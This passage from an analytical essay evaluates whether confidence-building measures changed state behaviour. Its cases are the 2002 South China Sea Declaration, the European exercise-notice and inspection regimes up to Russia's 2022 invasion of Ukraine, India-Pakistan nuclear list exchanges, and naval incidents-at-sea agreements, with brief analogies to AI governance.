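In clause 4 of ASEAN's *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea* (2002), the claimants undertake to settle their disputes peacefully, through "friendly consultations and negotiations". In clause 5 they promise to exercise self-restraint, to leave uninhabited features uninhabited, and to try to build trust through steps such as voluntary notice of joint military exercises. Clause 6 lists cooperative projects they may undertake, and clause 10 makes a proper code of conduct a later goal. The declaration has no monitoring or complaints procedure, though the parties say they are ready to hold regular consultations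 on how they are observing it.

### Self-restraint

The parties promised restraint in activities that would "complicate or escalate disputes", but the only such activity they specified was settling uninhabited features. The first serious test came in April 2012 at Scarborough Shoal, an isolated feature north of the Spratly Islands, where the Philippines found Chinese fishermen with a catch it considered illegal. Manila might have confiscated the fish and released the crews, but Chinese ships escorted the boats away first. The two governments communicated mostly through embassies and the press, so each was surprised by the other's ship movements and saw them as escalation. Back-channel talks reduced the number of ships, and the Philippines then withdrew. China did not immediately follow, and after Manila publicised the deal, China called off its withdrawal and ended up in control of the shoal.

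Wilkinson finds some evidence that the Philippines tried to reduce tensions early on, but none that China did until the very end. The Philippine restraint is hard to credit to the Declaration, since it could equally reflect the Philippines' weak position.

Manila then took China to an international tribunal. China called this a breach of the Declaration, and the phrase "friendly consultations and negotiations" gave that claim some textual support. Each side could therefore accuse the other of breaking the same text, and no one was responsible for deciding which was right.

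The land reclamation was a plainer case. According to Wilkinson, China started dredging in the Spratlys around September 2013 and did not release a ministerial statement about it until March 2015, 18 months later. GMA News puts the total reclaimed area at nearly 3,000 acres (about 12 square kilometres) and lists radars, surface-to-air missiles and landing strips on formerly submerged reefs. It dates the reclamation to after the tribunal's ruling of July 2016, but Wilkinson has it essentially complete before then. Wilkinson calls the Declaration "a dead letter" as a restraint.

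Other claimants had also reclaimed land and built military facilities after 2002, on a much smaller scale, but the gap has been shrinking. Fulcrum's 2025 analysis *The Elusive Code* reports that Vietnam was dredging at a rate that could match China's acreage within the year. As in the stag hunt, Vietnam had good reason to think that holding back alone would only leave it behind.

The confrontations continued. In May 2014 China sent an oil rig into waters near the Paracel Islands that Vietnam also claims, and dozens of vessels from the two countries rammed each other and fired water cannon. Since 2023 the worst friction has been between China and the Philippines. A photograph in Global Rift's *The South China Sea Code Missed Its Deadline. Again* (2026) shows a Chinese coast guard ship firing its water cannon near a Philippine coast guard ship off Second Thomas Shoal on 5 August 2023. ABC News'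 *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026) shows a water cannon blast hitting a Philippine resupply vessel on its way to the same shoal on 5 March 2024. By then China and ASEAN had agreed to speed up their talks on a code of conduct. According to AsiaOne's *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct* (2026), the Philippines accuses China of dangerous manoeuvres inside its exclusive economic zone, the waters where it has sole rights to resources. China accuses the Philippines of intruding and describes its own conduct as lawful and professional.

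The Declaration does not explain why these confrontations have stayed below the level of war, with water cannon used instead of guns. Earlier clashes were deadlier. China drove South Vietnamese forces out of the Paracels in 1974, and a clash at Johnson South Reef in 1988 killed more than 70 Vietnamese. But the Mischief Reef crisis passed without fighting in 1995, seven years before the Declaration was signed. The United States has also warned repeatedly that it must defend the Philippines against an armed attack, which gives China a strong reason to avoid gunfire regardless of what it signed in 2002.

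### Empty reefs

The claimants have come closest to keeping their promise not to inhabit uninhabited features. None of the crises that Wilkinson describes between 2012 and 2016 began with a state putting people on an empty reef. China built its artificial islands on reefs it already occupied, such as Mischief Reef, so it could add runways and missiles without literally breaking the promise. At most, the clause prevented new occupations like the one that had prompted it, while still allowing claimants to fortify the features they held.

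Scarborough Shoal is the exception, because China controlled it but did not build there during those years. Wilkinson attributes this to deterrence rather than confidence-building. I think that is probably right, though the evidence doesn't rule out a small role for the Declaration. China could also keep others away from the shoal with ships alone, which made a garrison less necessary.

Unlike the rest of the Declaration, including its call for "self-restraint", this clause names a specific act, which anyone with a satellite image could detect. A government that built on an empty reef would know that it would be caught within days, and that nobody would accept the excuse that it had read the text differently.

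### Notice and joint projects

The notice clause is weak because it is voluntary and covers only "joint/combined" military exercises, so a state that exercises alone is not expected to warn anyone. In practice, this puts more of the burden on countries that train with allies, as the Philippines does with the United States, than on China. The signatories also did not specify how large an exercise must be to call for notice or how early the notice should come, both of which the Helsinki measures had fixed.

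The parties also promised, again voluntarily, to exchange "relevant information", but the 18 months of dredging show that this promise had little effect. Wilkinson reports that by July 2016 nobody had used any of the trust-building steps in clause 5 in connection with tensions in the South China Sea. These measures failed because the parties did not carry them out, and arguably also because purely voluntary steps are hard to violate.

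The cooperative projects should have been easier, because none required anyone to give up a claim. They included environmental protection, marine research, search and rescue, and work against piracy. A joint working group first met in August 2005, but it took six years and 21 drafts to produce guidelines for carrying out the Declaration. The guidelines were finished in July 2011 and led to another round of negotiations the following January. The parties shelved the one project that dealt directly with the danger, safety of navigation and communication at sea, as too contentious, and by July 2016 they had not carried out any of the projects.

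Part of the trouble was how the Declaration was drafted. Wilkinson distinguishes between measures that foreign ministries design from the top down and measures that navies or coast guards propose to solve a problem they have. Foreign ministries started from the goal of a calmer sea and looked for words that everyone could sign. Wilkinson suggests that sailors would have started with particular worries, such as the militarisation of reefs, and asked what would relieve them. China made progress harder still by insisting that cooperation wait for strategic trust, which the projects were supposed to create.

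### The code of conduct

The code that clause 10 promised remains unfinished. ABC News dates the start of negotiations to 2005, while Fulcrum dates it to 2018, after discussions that began in 2014. In 2023 the two sides set a deadline of the end of 2026. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, pushed hard to meet it, with negotiating rounds about once a month.

ASEAN and China missed their end-2026 deadline for concluding the code of conduct. *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that on 15 November the Philippine foreign secretary, Ma. Theresa Lazaro, announced provisional agreement on about 80% of the draft's paragraphs. Two days later President Marcos called the talks "85 to 90 per cent" done, according to Global Rift. These figures overstate progress, because some paragraphs are harder to agree on than others.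 Lazaro guessed that another five or six months might be enough. Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair and the unfinished talks in 2027.

Negotiators have agreed that the 2002 Declaration will be the foundation of the code of conduct, which settles one of four major issues. They still disagree about where the code would apply, how to define sensitive terms, and whether it should be legally binding. Fulcrum lists "self-restraint" and "incident" among the terms still bracketed as unsettled in 2025, so after more than two decades the parties had not agreed on what they promised in 2002.

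China prefers a flexible political document to a binding code, and has resisted ASEAN's proposals for reporting and monitoring. According to Fulcrum, though, it might accept a binding code if it got the wording it wanted. Chinese proposals have included bans on joint exercises and on oil and gas development with outside countries, as well as notice and consent rules that would in effect give Beijing a veto over its neighbours' partnerships. A binding code on those terms would restrain the Philippines and Vietnam far more than China.

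ASEAN's members also disagree about the legal basis for claims to the sea. Most of the claimants want it to be the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea alone, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are more willing to accept vaguer references to international law. Some countries might also need to ratify a binding text, which would delay it further.

China's response to the tribunal's 2016 ruling suggests that a legally binding code without monitoring would do little more than the Declaration has done. The ruling was binding on China and the Philippines, and it found that China's sweeping claims had no basis in international law, but China rejected it and kept its islands. The Filipino political scientist Aries Arugay, quoted by Cepeda, fears that a binding code could do worse than the Declaration by restricting the Philippines without meaningfully restricting China.

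Fulcrum advises against treating legal force as the measure of success. It recommends a political code with defined terms, regular consultations and reporting. In the meantime, it recommends upgrading the Declaration with hotlines between navies and coast guards and advance notice of exercises. This is sensible, but it would need China to accept the reporting it has so far refused, and there is no sign that dropping the demand for legal force would be enough to persuade it.

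### The price of talking

In *Rethinking Confidence-building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argued, in Wilkinson's summary, that governments like these measures because they are easy to negotiate. They require little political will, apply equally to both sides and constrain neither very much, so they offer an appearance of progress on problems that nobody can solve. Negotiating them also uses up goodwill and diplomatic effort, and if talks collapse or one side appears to cheat, the parties may trust each other less than they did at the start. Desjardins thought vague first agreements worthwhile only if they grew into specific ones that the parties could verify.

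The Declaration hasn't grown in that way, and Wilkinson sees signs of the harm. China can suspend talks whenever it dislikes something another claimant has done, which makes the talks a reward for good behaviour towards Beijing. Some analysts accuse China of a policy of "talk and take", using the negotiations as cover while it strengthens its position. Wilkinson adds that ASEAN's fixation on a grand code may have crowded out smaller measures with a better chance of working.

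The Declaration froze almost nothing in the South China Sea, and the years of talks that followed favoured China, which had the most dredgers for building artificial islands. A freeze would have served the weaker claimants rather well, even though a common objection to confidence-building is that it freezes the status quo and so favours whoever already holds the ground.

The usual reply is that talking has value in itself. James Macintosh, whom Wilkinson cites, held that negotiating transforms a relationship even when the particular measures fail. This argument has some merit. China and ASEAN held at least ten rounds of talks in 2026, during a bitter quarrel between China and that year's chair, and a government that is still negotiating has somewhere to take a complaint. But these contacts have helped least during the worst crises. ABC News notes that clashes at sea have at times delayed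 the negotiations, and in 2012, ten years after the Declaration, Manila and Beijing had no direct line to settle who was leaving Scarborough Shoal.

Whether talk displaced harder diplomacy depends on what else was available. A binding settlement was probably not available, given that the drafts before 2002 could not be reconciled and that China later refused to accept the tribunal's ruling. Smaller, more practical steps were possible. In 2014, while ASEAN and China were still discussing how to carry out the Declaration, the region's navies accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in a separate forum that kept sovereignty off the agenda.

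## Did advance notice and military transparency change behaviour?

Europe is a fairer test than the 2002 Declaration of whether advance notice changes a rival's behaviour, because European states adopted more precise notice rules in 1975 and tightened them several times over the next 25 years. India and Pakistan offer another test, because they exchange lists and notices under legally binding agreements and have fought each other in the meantime.

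### Helsinki: notice without a duty

Neutral and non-aligned countries, rather than the superpowers, pushed for the military measures in the Helsinki Final Act, according to Darilek. The Soviet Union accepted them reluctantly. Lachowski (2004) explains in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* that the full Western proposals would have limited Moscow's freedom to put military pressure on its own allies. Soviet negotiators insisted that the measures be voluntary, although nothing in the Final Act was legally binding. On Soviet territory the measures covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the European border, and host states could decide whether to invite observers.

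Governments did begin to send notices. In October 1975, two months after the signing, a British minister told parliament that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had announced no manoeuvres but was not known to have held any with more than 25,000 troops (Hansard, 1975). By March 1978, NATO countries had announced seven manoeuvres above that size, Warsaw Pact countries six and non-aligned countries one (Hansard, 1978).

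In a declassified cable published by Unredacted (2014), a blog about government records, American officials concluded about 18 months after the signing that the Soviet Union had signed before its foreign ministry was ready. The military, which had apparently lost its place in the talks at the last minute, stalled for six months until the two sides found a compromise. It then handled the notices for the only two exercises Moscow had announced. Soviet generals now had to tell the West about exercises they would have preferred to keep quiet, but they still controlled what the notices contained.

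The first serious test of the measures came in Poland, where the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule. In August 1980 East Germany announced an exercise of about 40,000 troops on its own territory and in nearby parts of the Baltic. In the spring of 1981 four Warsaw Pact armies exercised on Polish soil without notice, on the grounds that they had stayed below 25,000 troops. That autumn the Soviet Union gave notice of another exercise but left out its name and size, which was apparently about 100,000 troops. The location given was so vague that it covered an area about as large as Poland. Lachowski concludes that the measures had almost no effect on Soviet conduct in the crisis. They may even have helped Moscow, since announcing an exercise of 40,000 troops near a frightened neighbour can itself be a threat.

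Western governments looked for loopholes too. At Helsinki, states promised to give notice of "manoeuvres" but could choose whether to announce troop "movements". The blog Unredacted argues that the United States used this distinction in 1983 to avoid announcing Reforger, which sent about 40,000 troops to Europe as part of a series of NATO exercises ending in a simulated nuclear release. It infers this from earlier American practice, because the government had not yet released the 1983 cables that could settle the matter.

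Notices had a clearer effect on the governments that received them. Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, studied NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017. The size of an exercise rarely made NATO more worried about Moscow's intentions, because the alliance already knew how strong the Soviet forces were. Breaches of the notice rules did, because NATO took them as evidence that Moscow did not feel bound by rules. Under these rules, which Hughes calls a "tripwire", even a careless omission can look like hostile intent.

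### Stockholm: inspectors at 36 hours' notice

The Stockholm Document of 1986 replaced the voluntary parts of the Helsinki system with "politically binding" ones and extended them to the Ural Mountains. Its successor, the Vienna Document, lowered the thresholds again in the early 1990s. The table, based on Lachowski and the State Department, gives the main limits for ground forces.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
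|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Notice required from | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state | Up to three a year, plus visits to check data on units |

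Inspection was the biggest change. Under the Stockholm rules, a state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and demand to inspect it. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, but it could not delay the inspection by disputing the other state's reasons for requesting it. No state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country.

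This was a sharp reversal for Moscow, which in 1955 had denounced President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual overflights as an attempt to legalise spying. In September 1986 it accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory for the first time, as the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported. According to the State Department's history, the breakthrough in the talks came late that summer, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspections. Gorbachev's change of policy therefore made the inspections possible, and the case that the earlier Helsinki notices produced that change is much weaker.

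States followed the new rules fairly well. In 1987, the first year, they carried out 48 exercises large enough to require notice, compared with the 14 large manoeuvres announced in the two and a half years after Helsinki. Most of that increase came from the lower threshold. A British defence minister told parliament in 1989 that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied (Hansard (1989)), and a year later the Foreign Office called inspections a routine part of the system (Hansard (1990)). Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, counted 18 inspections and found from the reports that states seemed willing to follow the rules in all of them, though there were rumours that some hosts or inspectors had not kept to the spirit of the rules.

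The text left a large gap by exempting from the 42 days' notice any exercise that commanders called without warning their own troops. The host had to announce such an exercise only when it began, and to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. The exemption had a purpose, since armies need to test how quickly they can respond to an alarm, but Darilek pointed out that a state could also use these alerts to intimidate a neighbour in a crisis.

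### Vienna: fewer exercises to announce

The Vienna Document of 1990 added a computer network linking the capitals and a yearly exchange of data on forces and equipment. It also created a duty, which became important in Ukraine, to consult about "unusual" military activities. The 1992 version limited each state to one exercise of more than 40,000 troops every two years.

By Lachowski's count, the number of exercises large enough to need notice fell from 48 in 1987 to 27 in 1989, 10 in 1990 and 6 in 1992. States applied the same troop threshold throughout this period, so a change in the threshold does not explain the drop. After they lowered it, the number stayed between 1 and 8 a year through 2003, when it was 1.

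Lachowski attributes the decline in large exercises mainly to causes other than the measures: the end of the Cold War, smaller armies and budgets, computer simulation, and public annoyance at tanks on the roads. The timing fits these causes better. NATO's total fell from 21 to 4 between 1987 and 1990 and the Warsaw Pact's from 25 to 4, just as the confrontation that had justified the exercises was ending. The measures may have contributed a little, because a state that has to announce a large exercise months ahead and host foreign officers might prefer to hold a small one. But nobody can separate their effect from that of the end of the Cold War.

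As armies shrank, fewer of their activities reached the thresholds for advance notice. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering the threshold to 5,000 troops, but the participating states could not agree. NATO countries had argued earlier in the decade that lower limits would interfere with ordinary training. Russia wanted rules for naval exercises, which the United States had long opposed. Each side resisted rules on the activities it relied on most. Some governments volunteered more than the rules required. From 2003, for example, Turkey announced its largest exercise even when it fell below the threshold. But this openness was easiest for states that faced little threat.

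The last full revision of the Vienna Document came in 2011 and ended an 11-year deadlock, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. Russia then said it would agree to modernise the document further only if NATO changed its behaviour, while NATO members accused Russia of exploiting loopholes in it.

### Staying under the limit

The most common accusation was that Russia divided large exercises into smaller ones. Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, reports NATO's complaint that Russia presented a big exercise as a mix of regular and surprise drills, each below the 13,000 troops at which observers must be invited. This is possible partly because the Stockholm text applies to forces in one exercise "under a single operational command". If 36,000 soldiers train in neighbouring areas under one command, the state must give notice and invite observers.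 If they train as three separate exercises of 12,000, it only has to give notice, and if they train as five of 7,200, it has to do neither. A company could avoid giving notice of a large AI training run in much the same way, by splitting the run.

States have also often disputed troop numbers. Lachowski describes an exercise around Kaliningrad, a Russian enclave between Poland and Lithuania, that allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts but was officially below the level that required notice. Western governments made a similar allegation about Zapad 2017, an exercise by Russia and Belarus. Inspections are supposed to settle such disputes, but states usually use most of their yearly quotas in the first few months. By the autumn, an alarmed government's neighbour may already have received all the inspections it has to accept that year.

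Evasion of this kind is some evidence that the rules mattered, because a government that didn't care could have ignored them. Russia apparently thought an open breach was worth avoiding. However, the changes it made were to the paperwork and organisation of its exercises, and the number of troops near the border may have stayed much the same.

### Ukraine asks for an explanation

Under the Vienna Document's risk-reduction procedure, which has no fixed troop threshold, a state worried by "unusual and unscheduled" military activity outside normal peacetime locations can demand an explanation. The other state must reply within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can request a meeting with the other state, which interested governments may join, and then a meeting of all participating states. The research institute SIPRI noted that the procedure had already drawn attention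 during the 2014 crisis in Ukraine.

Ukraine invoked it on 7 April 2021, when Russian forces were gathering near its border and in occupied Crimea, according to Rubryka's *Escalation in the east*. Russia replied that it was conducting no unusual military activities and stayed away from the meeting on 10 April, Ukraine's foreign ministry told Rubryka. On 14 April the OSCE's two main decision-making bodies met jointly and urged Moscow to de-escalate, Ukrinform's *Escalation in eastern Ukraine* reports. *On Russia's Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (2021), by the US Mission to the OSCE, quotes the chief of the Russian general staff as saying that the recent activity had included 300,000 servicemen. That figure covered more than the Ukrainian border, but it is hard to reconcile with Russia's reply.

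Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions that May. The inspectors' report remains restricted to OSCE governments. Russia also withdrew some of its forces, but there is no good evidence that the procedure was the reason, and in November it sent thousands of troops back.

In January 2022, Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, and Russia refused, reportedly citing Covid-19. The inspection rules allow a host to decline when events outside its control prevent an inspection, and have no procedure for overruling a false excuse.

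On 11 February Ukraine invoked the procedure again. It asked Russia for the purpose, location and end date of its activities and the types of units and equipment involved, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. On 13 February the Ukrainian foreign minister said Russia had not replied and called for a meeting within 48 hours (Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*). Suspilne reported that Ukraine later acknowledged a Russian letter but said it had arrived after the deadline and contained no substantive answer.

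In a statement reprinted in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*, Moscow said it had answered out of a commitment to openness, even though it objected to how Ukraine described Crimea. It denied any unusual activity, so it saw no grounds for the procedure. In a formal reply on 14 February, it refused to attend any meeting and opposed any resulting decision. It also accused Ukraine of massing forces and shelling civilians in the Donbas region.

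Darilek notes that the 1990 negotiators left "unusual" without a numerical definition so that states could ask about anything that alarmed them. This also let the state under suspicion deny that the rule applied, and no neutral body could decide whether it did.

Representatives of 44 states came to the consultation with Russia on 15 February, but Russia did not attend. It also missed the meeting on 18 February, to which all the participating states were invited. According to the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine told the meeting that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were close to its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. Ukraine recommended that Russia withdraw them and explain its plans, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

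### What the refusal achieved

Davis concludes that the Vienna Document drew critical attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. I think this is right, though even the warning was less useful than it sounds. Governments did not need the procedure to find the troops, since Canada's delegation cited commercial satellite images showing more than 150,000 of them near Ukraine. The procedure added Russia's public refusal to explain them.

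In theory, a refusal can warn of an attack. Darilek described a dilemma in which an attacker under strict inspection rules must either comply and risk discovery or refuse and lose surprise. Russia refused, and the dilemma was mild because it no longer had much surprise to lose and the procedure imposed no other penalty. Russia had also refused in April 2021 and did not invade that spring, so a government could reasonably treat a second refusal as normal Russian behaviour and not as a sign of war.

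Belarus did engage, but was hardly more reassuring. When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked about its joint exercise with Russia that February, it replied that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. It took part in the talks, and on 14 February it and Ukraine agreed to let each other observe their exercises. At the OSCE's *84th Joint Meeting of the PC and the FSC* (2022), Lithuania argued that the process could work only if the responding state engaged with it. The European Union thanked Belarus for engaging but said that it had not given adequate numbers. Ten days after the agreement on observers, Russian forces attacked Ukraine from Belarusian territory. Critics of the Helsinki measures had feared something much like this, an announced exercise just before an invasion.

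The European system was fully adopted, and states generally complied while relations were good. When Russia was preparing for war, its compliance was formal at best. Notice and inspection can remove mistaken fears, and may have done so many times without anyone recording it. But Ukraine's fear was correct, and a state that has decided to attack does not want to reassure its victim.

Some routine exchanges still continued. Davis notes that during the first year of the war, Russia and Ukraine both reported their arms imports and exports for 2021. Those reports did not reveal upcoming troop movements, which probably made them easy to keep sending.

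### India and Pakistan's lists

On 1 January each year, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement that forbids attacks on these sites. According to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, it entered into force on 27 January 1991, and the exchanges began in 1992. Unlike the European documents, the agreement is legally binding.

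India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations despite fighting in Kargil in 1999 and again from 7 to 10 May 2025. ABC News' *Pakistan and India conduct annual exchange of lists of nuclear assets* reported the January 2025 exchange. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) reported another on 1 January 2026, when relations were frozen. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counted it as the 35th in a row.

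The conflict did not interrupt the exchange, partly because it fell between two of the annual dates. Handing over a list also takes little effort. Diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi exchange the lists simultaneously, so neither side has to go first, and unlike a hotline, the exchange does not need anyone to answer during a crisis. The lists give locations without giving access to the sites, which avoids much of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman see as the main obstacle to inspections. Outsiders can't judge how complete the lists are, because the Pakistani announcement confirms the exchange without publishing them.

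The two countries have exchanged lists thirty-five times, which shows compliance but not whether a commander has ever changed a plan because of the lists. The important promise is not to attack the sites, and both countries have strong reasons to keep it anyway. A strike on a reactor could spread radiation across the border, and one on a weapons facility could bring nuclear retaliation. The lists may still help a cautious commander by identifying sites to avoid, especially ones that look like ordinary military targets.

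Two other agreements are closer to the European model. In 1991 India and Pakistan agreed to give each other advance notice of major military exercises and troop movements, and in 2005 they agreed to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. Both are formal agreements rather than political declarations. The missile notices fit particularly well with Ling's account of why enemies cooperate, because a missile can cross the border within minutes, leaving the other side very little time to find out whether it was a test.

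It is much harder to establish whether the two governments kept sending these notices during the fighting of May 2025. Officials send a notice only when their government plans an exercise or a test, and there is no yearly announcement, so the January exchange doesn't show that the notices continued. Even if they did, neither army would have learned much about the strikes from them, because the agreements cover exercises and tests, and neither country had promised to announce an attack.

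## Did agreed rules of conduct hold at sea and on disputed borders?

Unlike notice rules, which cover what a state announces, rules of conduct cover what its sailors, pilots and soldiers do when they meet the other side, who can see at once whether they comply. The US and Soviet navies followed such rules through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Later agreements between other rivals have a more mixed record, largely because one side had less reason to fear an accident.

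### The navies' agreement of 1972

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the American aircraft carrier Essex, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) places the crash near the end of almost a decade of dangerous encounters between the two navies. The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970.

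Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think détente helped change Moscow's mind, but that the most important reason was probably fear that an accident would escalate. In 1970 the Soviet navy held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 vessels. They explain that a collision in such crowded waters could have drawn in other ships before leaders on either side could stop it. A Soviet interpreter admitted privately during the negotiations that the navy's leaders doubted whether some young captains had the skill and maturity to operate near American ships. Each side was also sending ships and aircraft to spy on the other, so both had crews that the other could harass.

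Most rules in the Incidents at Sea Agreement name specific acts. Ships may not launch objects towards the other side's vessels or shine lights on their bridges, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics over them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally has to give three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. However, the agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and the two captains may disagree about how far that is.

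Pedrozo, citing an article by the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The agreement may not have caused all of that drop. Redden and Saunders describe an earlier marked drop, from late 1968 through 1969, when the two sides had no agreement and Washington had only complained. The number rose again in 1970.

The number of incidents also depends on how often ships meet. If encounters fall from 1,000 to 400 and incidents fall from 100 to 40, crews are behaving no more safely, because one encounter in ten still goes wrong. Encounters probably did not fall in the 1970s, because the Soviet navy was operating further from home. But a proper test would need the number of encounters, and would have to separate the effect of the rules from that of détente. For forty years the case for the agreement rested mostly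 on raw incident counts and officers' recollections. Ling's 2012 dissertation includes the first quantitative test of whether the agreement reduced dangerous incidents.

The crises of those years are better evidence than the annual totals. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo notes that no serious incidents occurred and partly credits the agreement. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid a naval battle anyway, but in crowded waters a captain's bad judgement can cause a collision neither wants.

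### A meeting that survived Afghanistan

Before the navies' first yearly review of the agreement, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation, which he headed, to show no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) quotes his instructions. They addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which a state refuses openness because its rival would learn too much. Officers could discuss how close a destroyer had come without discussing what it carried.

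The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review meeting due in Moscow on 12 May 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April, while the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed that month. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. Cifrino warned that Moscow might claim it breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate, and he argued that the United States could seek redress at the review. The delegation went to Moscow, raised the incidents and declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital.

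In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out," and they did. This is among the best evidence that a confidence-building measure can change behaviour, because relations were terrible and the harassment stopped soon after a complaint under the rules.

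Both sides changed their conduct after complaints from the other. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The US Navy changed its procedures after the Soviets objected to how American fighters approached their bombers. These changes were possible partly because the reviews were small, professional and mostly out of the news. Wilkinson lists these qualities among Winkler's reasons for the agreement's success, along with its simplicity and both sides' interest in keeping it.

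The Soviet navy also had its own reason to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the US delegation, thought Soviet officers valued it because no other branch of their armed forces had such a relationship with an American counterpart. When the Americans cut back on hospitality after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the navy had not carried it out. Most of these accounts come from American participants who were proud of the agreement, so they may make it look better than it was. But the dated events, especially the 1980 meeting, do not depend on anyone's impression of Soviet goodwill.

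The agreement worked less well where the two sides disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters where Washington claimed a right of innocent passage that Moscow rejected. The agreement covers the high seas, and its rules for safe sailing did not settle whether the American ships had a right to be there. The agreement also did not end dangerous encounters. Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*.

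### The Pacific successors

In 1998 the United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, had no detailed rules for encounters. Redden and Saunders report that American officers came to discuss how ships and aircraft could keep clear of each other, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

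The meetings did not prevent a collision in April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Military contacts stopped for more than a year. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed surveillance ship. Two cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in its path.

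The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, agreed in 2014, gives navies a shared set of signals and advises captains not to aim guns or fire-control radar at ships they meet. That November, the United States and China signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in air and maritime encounters, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft. Kraska (2017), in *Confidence Building Measures to Facilitate Navigation in the South China Sea*, classes both the code and the US-China texts as legally non-binding. Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, the multinational code has no body that examines individual incidents. The United States and China review their memorandum yearly under their 1998 agreement.

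Wilkinson compared four South China Sea measures and found that practical ones negotiated by armed forces worked better than those designed by diplomats. The code and the memorandum are both practical in this way, so vague drafting does not explain the trouble that followed.

Redden and Saunders concluded in 2012 that China was deliberately making US surveillance flights and voyages dangerous, hoping to persuade Washington to reduce them. Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance". China regards military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone as illegal and threatening, while the United States regards it as a routine freedom of the seas. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security.

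Conduct far from China's coast supports this explanation. Chinese and American ships on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden dealt with each other cooperatively and professionally. Chinese crews evidently knew how to behave safely, but behaved worse where their government wanted the Americans to leave.

China also relied on vessels that a naval agreement would not cover. According to Pedrozo, two civilian maritime agencies carried out the overwhelming majority of Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. In *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) find more generally that past talks on naval risk left out coastguards, maritime police and paramilitary fleets, though these have grown more active and some are heavily armed. An AI agreement that covered only armed forces would leave a larger gap, since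 private companies build and run most frontier models.

### What moved the number of intercepts

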